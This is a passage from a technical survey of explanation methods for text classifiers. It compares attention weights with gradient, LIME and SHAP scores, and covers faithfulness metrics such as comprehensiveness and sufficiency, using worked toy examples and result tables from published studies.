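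Summing is the natural choice for signed scores, which include integrated gradients, gradient times input and attention times gradient. The sum keeps the units of the output, and adding a negative word lowers it, which helps limit the span's length. The sign means the same for a span as for a word, as long as the display shows when large scores have cancelled out. The search for the highest sum, the fixed window and chunks with summed scores all work with signed scores. Peaks need the threshold based on positive scores. A developer who also wants the evidence against a label can reverse all the signs and search again.

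Attention weights have no such stopping point, because every word adds to the sum. The sum is safe only for comparing spans of equal length, so it suits the fixed window. To compare spans of different lengths, a developer can first subtract the average weight from every token's weight. In the toy text, the average is 0.17, and the span with the highest remaining sum is ", superb" at 0.22. This gives the search a place to stop, but a negative score means only that a word got less attention than average, not that it counts against the label. Peaks and the cliff scan also compare scores with the text's own mean, so they work for attention without a fixed length. The same advice applies to gradient norms and PR-AG, whose scores are never negative either.

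Clustering suits attention particularly well because attention gives every pair of words a non-negative weight, and the usual measure of a good division assumes that links are never negative. Pair scores from gradients can be negative, so the developer has to either drop their signs before clustering or cluster the positive and negative links separately.

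## Whether gradients and attention agree, and what agreement proves

In the toy text, attention ranks the comma first and gradient times input ranks "superb" first. When two heatmaps of the same decision differ, a reader needs a way to choose between them. Many researchers have accepted attention as an explanation if it agrees with gradients, meaning that both rank the words in a similar order.

### The correlation between attention and gradients

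Jain and Wallace began the dispute by arguing that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their main classifier was a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer. For contrast, they trained a simpler network in which each position's vector depends only on the word at that position. They used seven text classification datasets, several question-answering tasks, and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI.

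Their gradient score was the absolute value of gradient times input. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it, to measure how a word affects the output given the attention shown in the heatmap.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of words. Tau is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. The toy text has 15 pairs. The rankings by attention and by size of contribution put eight pairs in the same order and three in opposite orders, and the other four are tied in one of the rankings. Tau is therefore (8 − 3)/15, or 0.33.

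The table shows Jain and Wallace's average correlations, with one figure for each of the two classes.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradients | Simpler network: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short review sentences | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
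| Baseball or hockey messages | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| News topics | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Type of anemia in hospital records | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |

Attention and gradients are only weakly correlated in the LSTM. One possible reason is noise, since a long text contains many unimportant words whose ranking means little. Jain and Wallace accept that this could lower the rank correlation (tau), but they point out that it should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Except on SNLI, that correlation was higher than attention's correlation with either measure, by 0.2 or more on average.

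The high correlations in the simpler network support these explanations less than they appear to. When attention is fixed and each vector depends on one word, a word's gradient score is its attention weight multiplied by a factor for its own evidence. Both rankings therefore depend on the attention weight, as they do in the one-layer transformer that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, so they would tend to correlate even if attention were unrelated to which words held the evidence.

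Because the LSTM mixes information between words, a word's gradient score depends on all the attention weights, not only its own. Jain and Wallace suspect that this causes the low correlations. If they are right, the weights correctly describe how the network averages its vectors, but it is a mistake to display them over the original words.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's second expectation fails even in the toy classifier. If "plot" had a weight of 0.85, "superb" had 0.15 and the other tokens had none, the logit would still be 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, but the heatmap would highlight "plot", which contributes no evidence. Many combinations of the six weights give the same logit because they are reduced to a single number.

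Jain and Wallace took trained classifiers, shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word had originally received a very large weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the predicted probability by no more than 0.01.

They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. In the toy example, the divergence between the original and alternative weights is 0.40. In the trained LSTMs, the search often found alternative weights with a divergence close to the maximum. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the model gave "positive" a probability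 of 0.01 with either set.

In records of patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words are strong signs of the disease and the classifier needs to attend to them. The weights can therefore vary more without changing the prediction when a text's evidence is spread across many words.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results "convincing" and disputed only the experiments with alternative weights. They object that the layer that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace bypassed that layer and chose new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search had many weights to vary. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be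 unlikely to produce the weights they found. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

In the first of their four proposed tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the LSTM with equal attention weights on every position to see whether it needed learned attention. The F1 score fell by 0.07 for diabetes, 0.04 for anemia and 0.02 for IMDB, but by less than 0.01 for short review sentences and both topic datasets. If a classifier does equally well without learned attention, changing the attention weights should have little effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped the topic datasets from their later tests. One of those datasets, the baseball and hockey messages, also had by far the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's classification results.

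For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same LSTM from eight random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. The weights stayed similar on short review sentences, but on records of patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights seem less remarkable.

For the third test, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a small network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The fourth test was a trained adversary, a second LSTM that learned to match the original's predictions on all texts while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. Its training minimized

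(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights)

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. Such adversaries existed. On all four remaining datasets, an LSTM with weights at least 0.40 from the original's on average could classify about as well as the original. But a single model couldn't change its attention as freely as Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested, except on short review sentences.

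Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave an adversary's weights to the small network as well. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

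The original LSTM's weights helped the small network more than the weights it learned for itself, so they carry information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. The adversaries themselves still classified well with these weights, scoring 0.815 on short review sentences and 0.905 on IMDB, so poor classification doesn't explain the result. The diabetes result is harder to interpret because the adversary's own F1 had fallen to 0.690. On anemia, the adversary's weights were closer to the original's than on the other datasets, which may explain why they worked so well.

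The small network tests whether attention marks words that are useful on their own, not whether it shows how the LSTM reached a decision. An adversary can move the evidence from "superb" into the vector at the comma and then attend to the comma. Its weights would correctly show which vector it used, but the comma would give the small network no useful information, and a reader of the heatmap would be misled in the same way.

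The adversary is also a different classifier, and different classifiers can have different explanations, so its existence doesn't prove that the original's attention is unfaithful. It does show that accurate predictions don't guarantee a meaningful heatmap, and Wiegreffe and Pinter caution anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention. They consider attention better supported as a plausible explanation than as a faithful one.

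### The case for using gradients instead

Bastings and Filippova question why anyone would use attention to show a developer which input words mattered most to a prediction, when saliency methods are designed to do that. These methods include gradients, LRP and word removal, and most of them take account of the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step of it. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could use them as the explanation. They add that computing a gradient takes only one line of code in a standard library.

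The argument shows that gradients measure the right thing, but not that they measure it accurately. The results of integrated gradients depend heavily on the neutral input, and raw attention did at least as well as both gradient methods in Chrysostomou and Aletras's removal tests. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular saliency method, and they acknowledge that some are unreliable and that a list of word scores can explain a deep network only in a very narrow sense.

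"The Elephant in the Interpretability Room" limits its case for saliency over attention to developers who want faithful word scores. It accepts that attention may suit other users, and cites an experiment in which people finished a task faster with attention trained on human rationales than with ordinary or random attention. Replacing learned attention with equal weights badly damages a translation system, whereas random weights barely affect many text classifiers. Most of the dispute has therefore been about a task in which attention matters relatively little. Even in translation, though, saliency methods have matched words to their translations better than attention has.

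In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation of transformers are mistaken. They extract what they call efficient attention, the part of the attention matrix that affects the output. They find that in tasks that require context, this part provides minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for the model's output. This is a reason to study attention, but it doesn't justify reading the raw weights as an explanation, because the efficient part first has to be separated from the rest. Lopardo and colleagues point to theoretical work that makes raw weights look less informative. In transformers trained on strings of matching brackets, a layer's attention pattern can be almost random while accuracy stays high.

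### Other methods disagree too

Comparing attention with gradients is a sensible test only if established methods agree with one another. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked this on an LSTM like Jain and Wallace's and on DistilBERT. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, two approximations of Shapley values, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a neutral input, rather than gradients, back through the network. They used raw attention weights for the LSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT. They applied the methods to 500 texts per dataset for each of three separately trained copies of each model.

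The table compares how well attention and integrated gradients each agree with DeepLIFT, as measured by Kendall's tau. Quora is a dataset of question pairs, and the task is to find the duplicates.

| Dataset | DistilBERT: rollout | DistilBERT: integrated gradients | LSTM: attention | LSTM: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Short review sentences | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
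| MNLI sentence pairs | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Quora question pairs | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

On the LSTM, results on the two film review datasets support Jain and Wallace: integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agree strongly, and attention differs from both. But on DistilBERT, nearly all the methods disagree. Rollout is closer to DeepLIFT than integrated gradients is on every dataset, so it would beat integrated gradients if agreement with DeepLIFT were the test.

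On DistilBERT, only methods with a common basis agreed even moderately. Integrated gradients and the Shapley approximation built on it had correlations of 0.39 to 0.55, and DeepLIFT and the approximation built on it had correlations of 0.45 to 0.60. The two approximations are supposed to estimate the same Shapley values, yet their correlations with each other were only 0.04 to 0.18. Low agreement on a transformer is therefore not evidence against attention specifically.

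The methods sometimes disagree because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when methods share several choices, including the neutral input and the way they alter the text. It advises checking first that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units. It also cites a proof that no method can satisfy all three of linearity, completeness and a criterion resembling faithfulness.

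Attention fails such a check because it has no chosen output and no neutral input. In the toy classifier, how well it agrees with another method depends on the method. Attention is identical to the plain gradient with respect to the evidence, but its tau is 0.33 with gradient times input and (12 − 2)/15, or 0.67, with the size of each word's deletion effect. None of these numbers measures how much the comma contributed to the label.

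Measured agreement also depends on whether the scores keep their signs. Lopardo and colleagues compared LIME with the first-layer attention of a six-layer classifier on one negative review. The correlation was −0.42, but it became 0.67 when they ignored the signs of LIME's scores. A reader who saw only the first number would conclude that the methods contradict each other.

Kendall's tau also weights every pair of words equally, although readers mostly look at the brightest few. Neely and colleagues show six heatmaps of the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial". The maps look roughly similar, and nearly all highlight "technically", but their average tau is only 0.01. The opposite happens in the toy classifier, where attention and deletion have a tau of 0.67 but rank different tokens first. Comparing only the top words would address both problems,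 but it requires choosing how many words to compare.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods. They recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations fit human intuition for the task. This check can help users choose a readable display, but it measures plausibility, so it can't show which method is faithful.

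### Agreement on words and on spans

Two methods that highlight different words may still point to the same phrase. To measure this, a researcher needs a score for overlap between highlights. In 2023, Kamp and colleagues introduced one called agreement@k. For two methods, it works out as

agreement = (average number of words each method highlights) / (number of words highlighted by at least one)

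Agreement ranges from 0.5, when two methods highlight no words in common, to 1, when their highlights are identical. In the toy text, the top two tokens are the comma and "superb" by attention, and "superb" and "acting" by signed contribution. The methods highlight an average of two tokens each and three different tokens between them, so agreement is 2/3, or 0.67. If each highlighted token marks its whole chunk, attention marks the comma and "superb acting", while the contributions mark only "superb acting". The average is then 1.5 chunks, and two different chunks are marked, so agreement rises to 1.5/2, or 0.75, even though the attention weights and contributions haven't changed.

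Kamp and colleagues compared six methods on a DistilBERT model trained on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the important words. Two were LIME and Partition SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking parts of the text. The other four were gradients and integrated gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input. Agreement usually rose with the number of highlighted words, partly because two methods that highlight every word must agree. LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most, especially on the top few words. Pairs that included gradient times input or integrated gradients without the multiplication agreed least.

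In 2024, Kamp and colleagues repeated the comparison with spans, which they identified by combining peaks with chunks. Average agreement between pairs of methods was 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on spans. If two methods highlight the same number of units, these figures mean that they share about 36% of their tokens and 55% of their spans.

Spans are also easier to agree on by chance, because a sentence contains fewer of them. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans. By these estimates, agreement exceeded chance by 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for spans. But the estimates assume four highlighted words per sentence, while the peak rule selected between 4.5 and 7.3 on average, depending on the method, and more highlights lead to more chance overlap.

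Their second estimate corrects for this by shuffling each method's scores among the words and applying the same peak rule. Chance agreement then ranges from 0.56 to 0.60 for tokens and from 0.64 to 0.69 for spans. Across the six methods, it averages about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans. Actual agreement exceeds these averages by roughly 0.03 in both cases, so most of the apparent advantage of spans disappears. With the stricter threshold based on positive scores, unmultiplied integrated gradients agreed with other methods on spans at 0.61 to 0.64, slightly above the 0.59 expected by chance.

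Some of the disagreement on words has a clear pattern. Kamp and colleagues examined two-word phrases, such as "the ships", that plain gradients, gradient times input, LIME and Partition SHAP had all highlighted. Plain gradients picked the noun in 1,951 of these phrases, and in 899 of those, gradient times input picked the determiner. Both scores come from the same derivatives, but multiplying by the word's vector was enough to move the highlight from the noun to the determiner.

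Counting these cases as agreement is reasonable if a reader only needs to find the right phrase, but it hides a disagreement if the reader wants to know whether the classifier relied on the noun or the article. Kamp and colleagues note that the distinction between a phrase's main word and its modifier matters more in some tasks than in others. A sentiment classifier that relies on "superb" in "superb acting" behaves differently from one that relies on "acting".

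Kamp and colleagues found that two gradient scores can select different words from the same phrase. Neither of their studies included attention, so they do not measure how often attention and gradients do this.

### From agreement to faithfulness

Kamp and colleagues nevertheless think agreement can be used cautiously as a proxy for faithfulness. Scientists trust a finding more when different procedures reproduce it, and similarly, a method that agrees with most others is more likely to be right. They therefore speculate that gradient times input and the unmultiplied version of integrated gradients were among the less faithful methods in their study.

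Treating agreement as evidence of correctness assumes that the methods make independent errors. Methods that share a flaw can agree on a wrong answer. LIME and Partition SHAP both alter the text and observe the output, so they may share errors caused by unnatural inputs. Kamp and colleagues recognize that some methods agree by design and that a representative selection is hard to assemble. A majority among six methods could reflect only which kinds of method the researchers included. A developer can also train a model so that either its attention weights or its gradients are misleading.

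Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested more directly whether agreement implies faithfulness. They studied GPT-2 Small, a language model, on short film review sentences. They scored features from a sparse autoencoder rather than words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. They trained small sentiment classifiers on these features and explained them with SHAP (a method based on Shapley values), integrated gradients and gradient times input. Then they changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the difference between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

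For a classifier with one hidden layer, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none was statistically significant.

A linear classifier is an even clearer case, because the three methods are mathematically identical there and so agree perfectly. Their scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects but −0.05 with their direction, so their agreement was no evidence that they had the direction right. The classifier's own weights did much better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

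The methods explained the small classifiers, while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2 itself, which weakens the comparison. The classifiers may use features differently than GPT-2 does, in which case some of the mismatch doesn't come from errors in the methods. To check the measurement, Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted a sentiment word from some sentences and added a sentiment clause to others. The logit difference moved in the expected direction in 77% and 70% of cases, respectively, so it responded to sentiment, though imperfectly.

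Low agreement is also limited evidence. If two methods estimate the same quantity and give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. If they estimate different quantities, both can be right, as with attention and gradient times input in the toy classifier.

Researchers who measure faithfulness directly still have to choose a criterion. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which measures how badly word scores predict changes in the model's output. These criteria can rank the same explanations differently, so a researcher who reports that gradients are more faithful than attention, or the reverse, also has to justify the criterion.

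## Removing or keeping a span to see whether the classifier used it

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two of the most widely used criteria, both come from removal tests. If the toy classifier relied on "superb acting", its confidence in "positive" should fall when the phrase is removed and stay high when only the phrase is kept.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues define both measurements for ERASER. Write p(x) for the probability of the predicted class on the full text x, and r for the rationale:

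comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the classifier needed the rationale to make its prediction. Low sufficiency means the rationale alone was nearly enough for the prediction, so a more sufficient rationale scores lower, although some papers reverse the sign.

The full text has a 0.61 probability of being positive. As in the earlier deletion examples, we rescale the remaining attention weights to sum to one after a removal. Without "superb acting", the other four tokens hold 0.65 of the attention and contribute −0.40 to the logit. The new logit is −0.40/0.65 = −0.62, which lowers the probability to 0.35 and changes the label to "negative". With only "superb acting", the logit is 0.85/0.35 = 2.43 and the probability is 0.92.

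| Span | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb acting | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.92 | −0.31 |
| , | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| a dull plot | 0.79 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

"Superb acting" is the best rationale on both measurements. Its sufficiency is negative because the classifier gives the phrase alone a higher probability of being positive than the full text, which also contains "dull". The comma carries no evidence, and its sufficiency of 0.11 looks fairly good only because the full text's probability is just 0.11 above one half. Any span without evidence would get the same score, so researchers usually also report the score of randomly chosen words.

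Deleting the comma changes the logit only because the remaining attention weights are rescaled. If they kept their old values, the logit would stay at exactly 0.45. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, rescale the weights because the averaged vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way the classifier never encountered in training. In a transformer, the softmax rescales the weights automatically when a word is deleted from the input.

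Masking a word differs from deleting it because the mask token still takes some of the attention. Suppose mask tokens replaced "superb acting" in the toy text, keeping the same attention weights but contributing no evidence. The logit would be −0.40, and comprehensiveness would be 0.21 instead of the 0.26 found with deletion. Masking everything else would give a sufficiency of −0.09 instead of −0.31. Scores from a study that masks words are therefore not comparable with scores from one that deletes them.

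The two measurements can also give conflicting results for the same highlight. In the earlier example of attention self-repair, two positions hold the same evidence, and removing either one leaves the output unchanged. Each position then has a comprehensiveness of 0, as if the classifier had ignored it, and a sufficiency of 0, as if it explained the whole prediction.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree when the effect of a phrase depends on an interaction between its words. The classifier for "not good" described earlier has a logit of 1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −1 for "not good", so it gives "not good" a 0.73 probability of being negative. Removing "not" leaves "good" and lowers this probability to 0.27, a fall of 0.46. Removing the whole phrase leaves an empty text with a probability of 0.50, a fall of only 0.23. The single word therefore scores better than the phrase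 on comprehensiveness. The phrase scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 0 against 0.23 for "not" alone. A method that selects whole phrases can thus score worse on comprehensiveness than one that selects single words, even when the phrase better explains the decision.

### Averaging over several lengths

A gradient or attention method scores every word, so someone has to decide how many words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues suggest either using the average length of the human-marked rationales in the dataset, or removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaging the drops in probability. They average sufficiency over the same five lengths.

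The toy classifier shows why a single length can mislead. This table gives the fall in probability after deleting the top token and the top two tokens under three rankings:

| Ranking | First two tokens | Fall after one | Fall after two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | ",", "superb" | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Contribution, ignoring sign | "superb", "dull" | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
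| Signed contribution | "superb", "acting" | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Attention would rank last in a test that removed only one token and first, by a small margin, in a test that removed two. The average ranks it last. For both attention and signed contributions, the top two tokens are adjacent, so the same numbers apply to the best window of each length. A researcher testing spans can average over window lengths in the same way.

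Ignoring the sign makes the fall smaller because the test then removes "dull", which counts against the label, along with "superb", and the two removals partly cancel. Attention has the same problem at the third step, when "dull" is next in its ranking and removing it shrinks the fall from 0.27 to 0.01. Unsigned scores are therefore at a disadvantage on this test when texts mix praise and complaints.

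### Removing attention weights until the label changes

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim about attention than Jain and Wallace did. They asked only whether the weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer itself, regardless of what the encoder had done to the words beforehand. In the last attention layer, they set selected weights to zero and rescaled the others, then ran the rest of the classifier.

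They trained 24 classifiers, using six designs on each of four datasets: Yahoo questions sorted by topic, and reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon sorted by rating. Three of the designs apply attention to all the words at once. The other three apply it first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. Within each group, one design has a recurrent encoder that processes the full sequence, one has an encoder that covers only two neighbours on each side, and one has no encoder.

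Serrano and Smith first removed one item at a time. For the sentence-level classifiers with a recurrent encoder, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the label in only 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. In most of these cases, removing a random sentence instead would not have changed it, so attention did better than chance. But even when the largest weight exceeded another by 0.4, removing either sentence often had nearly the same effect. They suggest that texts repeat their evidence. For example, a question about sports may have several sentences that each reveal the topic.

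The second test removed items in order of importance until the label changed. A good ranking should change the label after few removals. Ideally, each ranking would be compared with the smallest set that changes the label, but a text with 100 words has about 10³⁰ possible sets, too many to check. Serrano and Smith therefore compared attention with three other rankings: a random order, the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight. In the toy classifier, both gradient rankings put "superb" first and change the label after one removal, while the attention ranking takes two.

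The trained classifiers gave a similar result. In each of the 16 with an encoder, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking outnumbered texts where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of the 16, they made up more than half of all the texts. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further.

In 14 of the 24 classifiers, removing only the item ranked highest by attention changed the label more often than removing only the item ranked highest by the gradient. The gradient ranking's advantage must therefore come mainly from texts that need several removals before the label changes. In all 24 classifiers, removing the product ranking's top item changed the label more often than removing the attention ranking's top item.

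In classifiers without an encoder, the label changed after a much smaller share of the words was removed than in classifiers with one, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. With a recurrent encoder and attention over all the words, the label often stayed the same until most of the weights were removed. Serrano and Smith suspect that the encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words across many positions. If so, a highlight based on such a classifier's attention would have to cover much of the text to include everything the label depends on.

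This experiment supports adding gradient information to attention, but it doesn't test gradients with respect to the input words. The gradient ranking also had an advantage, because it measures sensitivity to the same weights that the test sets to zero.

### Attention, gradients and LIME

In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues trained classifiers that pass BERT's vectors through an LSTM and one attention layer, then compared rankings of the words by attention, simple input gradients and LIME. In FEVER the task is to check a claim against a source text, in MultiRC to judge an answer to a question about a passage, and in CoS-E to answer a multiple-choice question that requires common sense. The scores are averages over the five lengths.

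| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: attention | Gradient | LIME | Sufficiency: attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 |

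DeYoung and colleagues conclude that gradients give more comprehensive rationales than attention, and the table shows this on every dataset. Attention scores better on sufficiency for all datasets except e-SNLI, but only by 0.009 to 0.015. On FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, attention's comprehensiveness is within 0.01 of the score for a random order, so the words it ranks highest were hardly more necessary than any others.

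The two remaining datasets have documents too long for these BERT classifiers, so DeYoung and colleagues used older word vectors. The resulting classifiers had F1 scores of only 0.43 and 0.47. No ranking had a comprehensiveness above 0.05, so these results are weak evidence about the methods.

LIME scores best in every row, partly because it derives its word scores from altered texts similar to those in the removal test. A user who wants to know how removing words affects the classifier may consider this similarity a strength.

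Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, reached a different verdict on LIME. They masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of ten, most important first, and measured the classifier's F1 score at each step. Their faithfulness score is the area under the resulting curve, so a low score means that performance fell early. They tested BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), with five trained copies of each, but did not include attention or integrated gradients. These are the results for BERT:

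| Score | e-SNLI sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input, averaged over coordinates | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Gradient times input, norm over coordinates | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

Averaging the products over the coordinates ranks words in the same order as their dot product, so the second row is gradient times input as defined earlier. It was close to random on the short texts and much worse on film reviews. Taking the norm of the same products gave the best results on the short texts. Atanasova and colleagues think that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. The sign of the dot product helps in the toy classifier because it is always right, but in BERT it may depend on a small remainder after large positive and negative terms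 cancel.

On film reviews, which average 835 tokens, none of BERT's explanations did clearly better than a random order. The gradient norm's score had a standard deviation of 9 across the five copies. The LSTM's score was much lower, at about 36, but its F1 before any masking was only 0.57, compared with 0.86 for BERT. A curve that starts lower tends to have less area under it, so this measure can't show which classifier's explanations are more faithful.

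The two studies got opposite results for LIME and gradients even on e-SNLI. In ERASER, LIME's comprehensiveness is more than twice the gradient's, while Atanasova and colleagues find the gradient norm clearly better than LIME. The studies used different networks and removed different shares of the text. ERASER also measured confidence in the predicted class, while Atanasova and colleagues measured agreement with the correct labels. Neither study shows which of these differences caused the reversal.

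### Comparisons on BERT in 2025

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, compared attention with and without gradients on three BERT classifiers. They masked the 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens with the largest scores. SST-2 contains short review sentences, and AG News contains news articles sorted by topic. Each cell lists comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

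| Score | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070, 0.279 | 0.039, 0.302 | 0.020, 0.296 |
| Attention, CLS row | 0.134, 0.221 | 0.133, 0.237 | 0.087, 0.208 |
| Attention × gradient, CLS row | 0.227, 0.153 | 0.236, 0.208 | 0.144, 0.170 |
| Attention × gradient, all rows | 0.152, 0.191 | 0.115, 0.229 | 0.086, 0.201 |
| SHAP | 0.219, 0.149 | 0.178, 0.179 | 0.163, 0.160 |

The gradient is again the derivative with respect to each attention weight, with negative values set to zero. Multiplying the attention weights in the CLS row by this gradient improves all six numbers. But when the products come from every row of the attention tables, comprehensiveness on IMDb and AG News is no better than for plain attention in the CLS row, so the choice of row matters too.

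Eggen and colleagues present the CLS scores as Shapley values but point out that in this case the Shapley calculation only rescales the scores. Multiplying attention by gradient does nearly as well as SHAP and takes less compute, because SHAP has to run the classifier many times. On IMDb, attention times gradient has the better (higher) comprehensiveness, and SHAP has the better (lower) sufficiency.

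The printed formulas add the falls in probability at 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% and divide by five. For comprehensiveness, the fall at 0% is always zero because no tokens are removed, so the score is 60% of the average fall at the other three levels. For sufficiency, the 0% step keeps no tokens, so it adds the same amount to every method's score. Neither effect changes the order of the methods in the table, but both prevent comparisons with ERASER.

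*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) includes integrated gradients, which do follow the computation back to the input words. Masking the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of tokens gave the same results for attention, rollout and integrated gradients as the later PR-XAI comparison. A second test masked the lowest-ranked 10% to 90%. Masking the bottom 90% leaves the top 10%, so this test measures sufficiency averaged over nine lengths, and lower scores are better.

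| Score | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.184 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| Rollout | 0.221 | 0.123 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.150 | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| Attention × gradient flow | 0.084 | 0.014 | 0.037 |

On IMDB, integrated gradients beat raw attention by only 0.02 when the top tokens were removed, but by 0.125 when the top tokens were kept and the bottom ones removed. A long review often repeats its verdict, so removing the most important words leaves other evidence in place. The last row is Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's own method. Like attention flow, it finds the maximum flow through the network, but it uses attention times gradient to set the capacities.

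Scores that include gradients did better in the 2025 results, but earlier results from Chrysostomou and Aletras show that a different test and a different choice of attention weights can reverse the ranking.

### Training a new classifier on the spans

All these tests give incomplete texts to a classifier that learned from complete ones, so its reaction may partly reflect the unnatural input. Jain and colleagues avoid this by training a new classifier on the extracted text. Their system, FRESH, has three parts:

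1. The support model is a BERT classifier trained on full texts. Its attention weights or gradients provide a score for each word.
2. The extractor uses the scores to select a fixed share of each text, either as the top-scoring words or as the best single window.
3. A new BERT classifier trains on the selected text alone and makes the final predictions.

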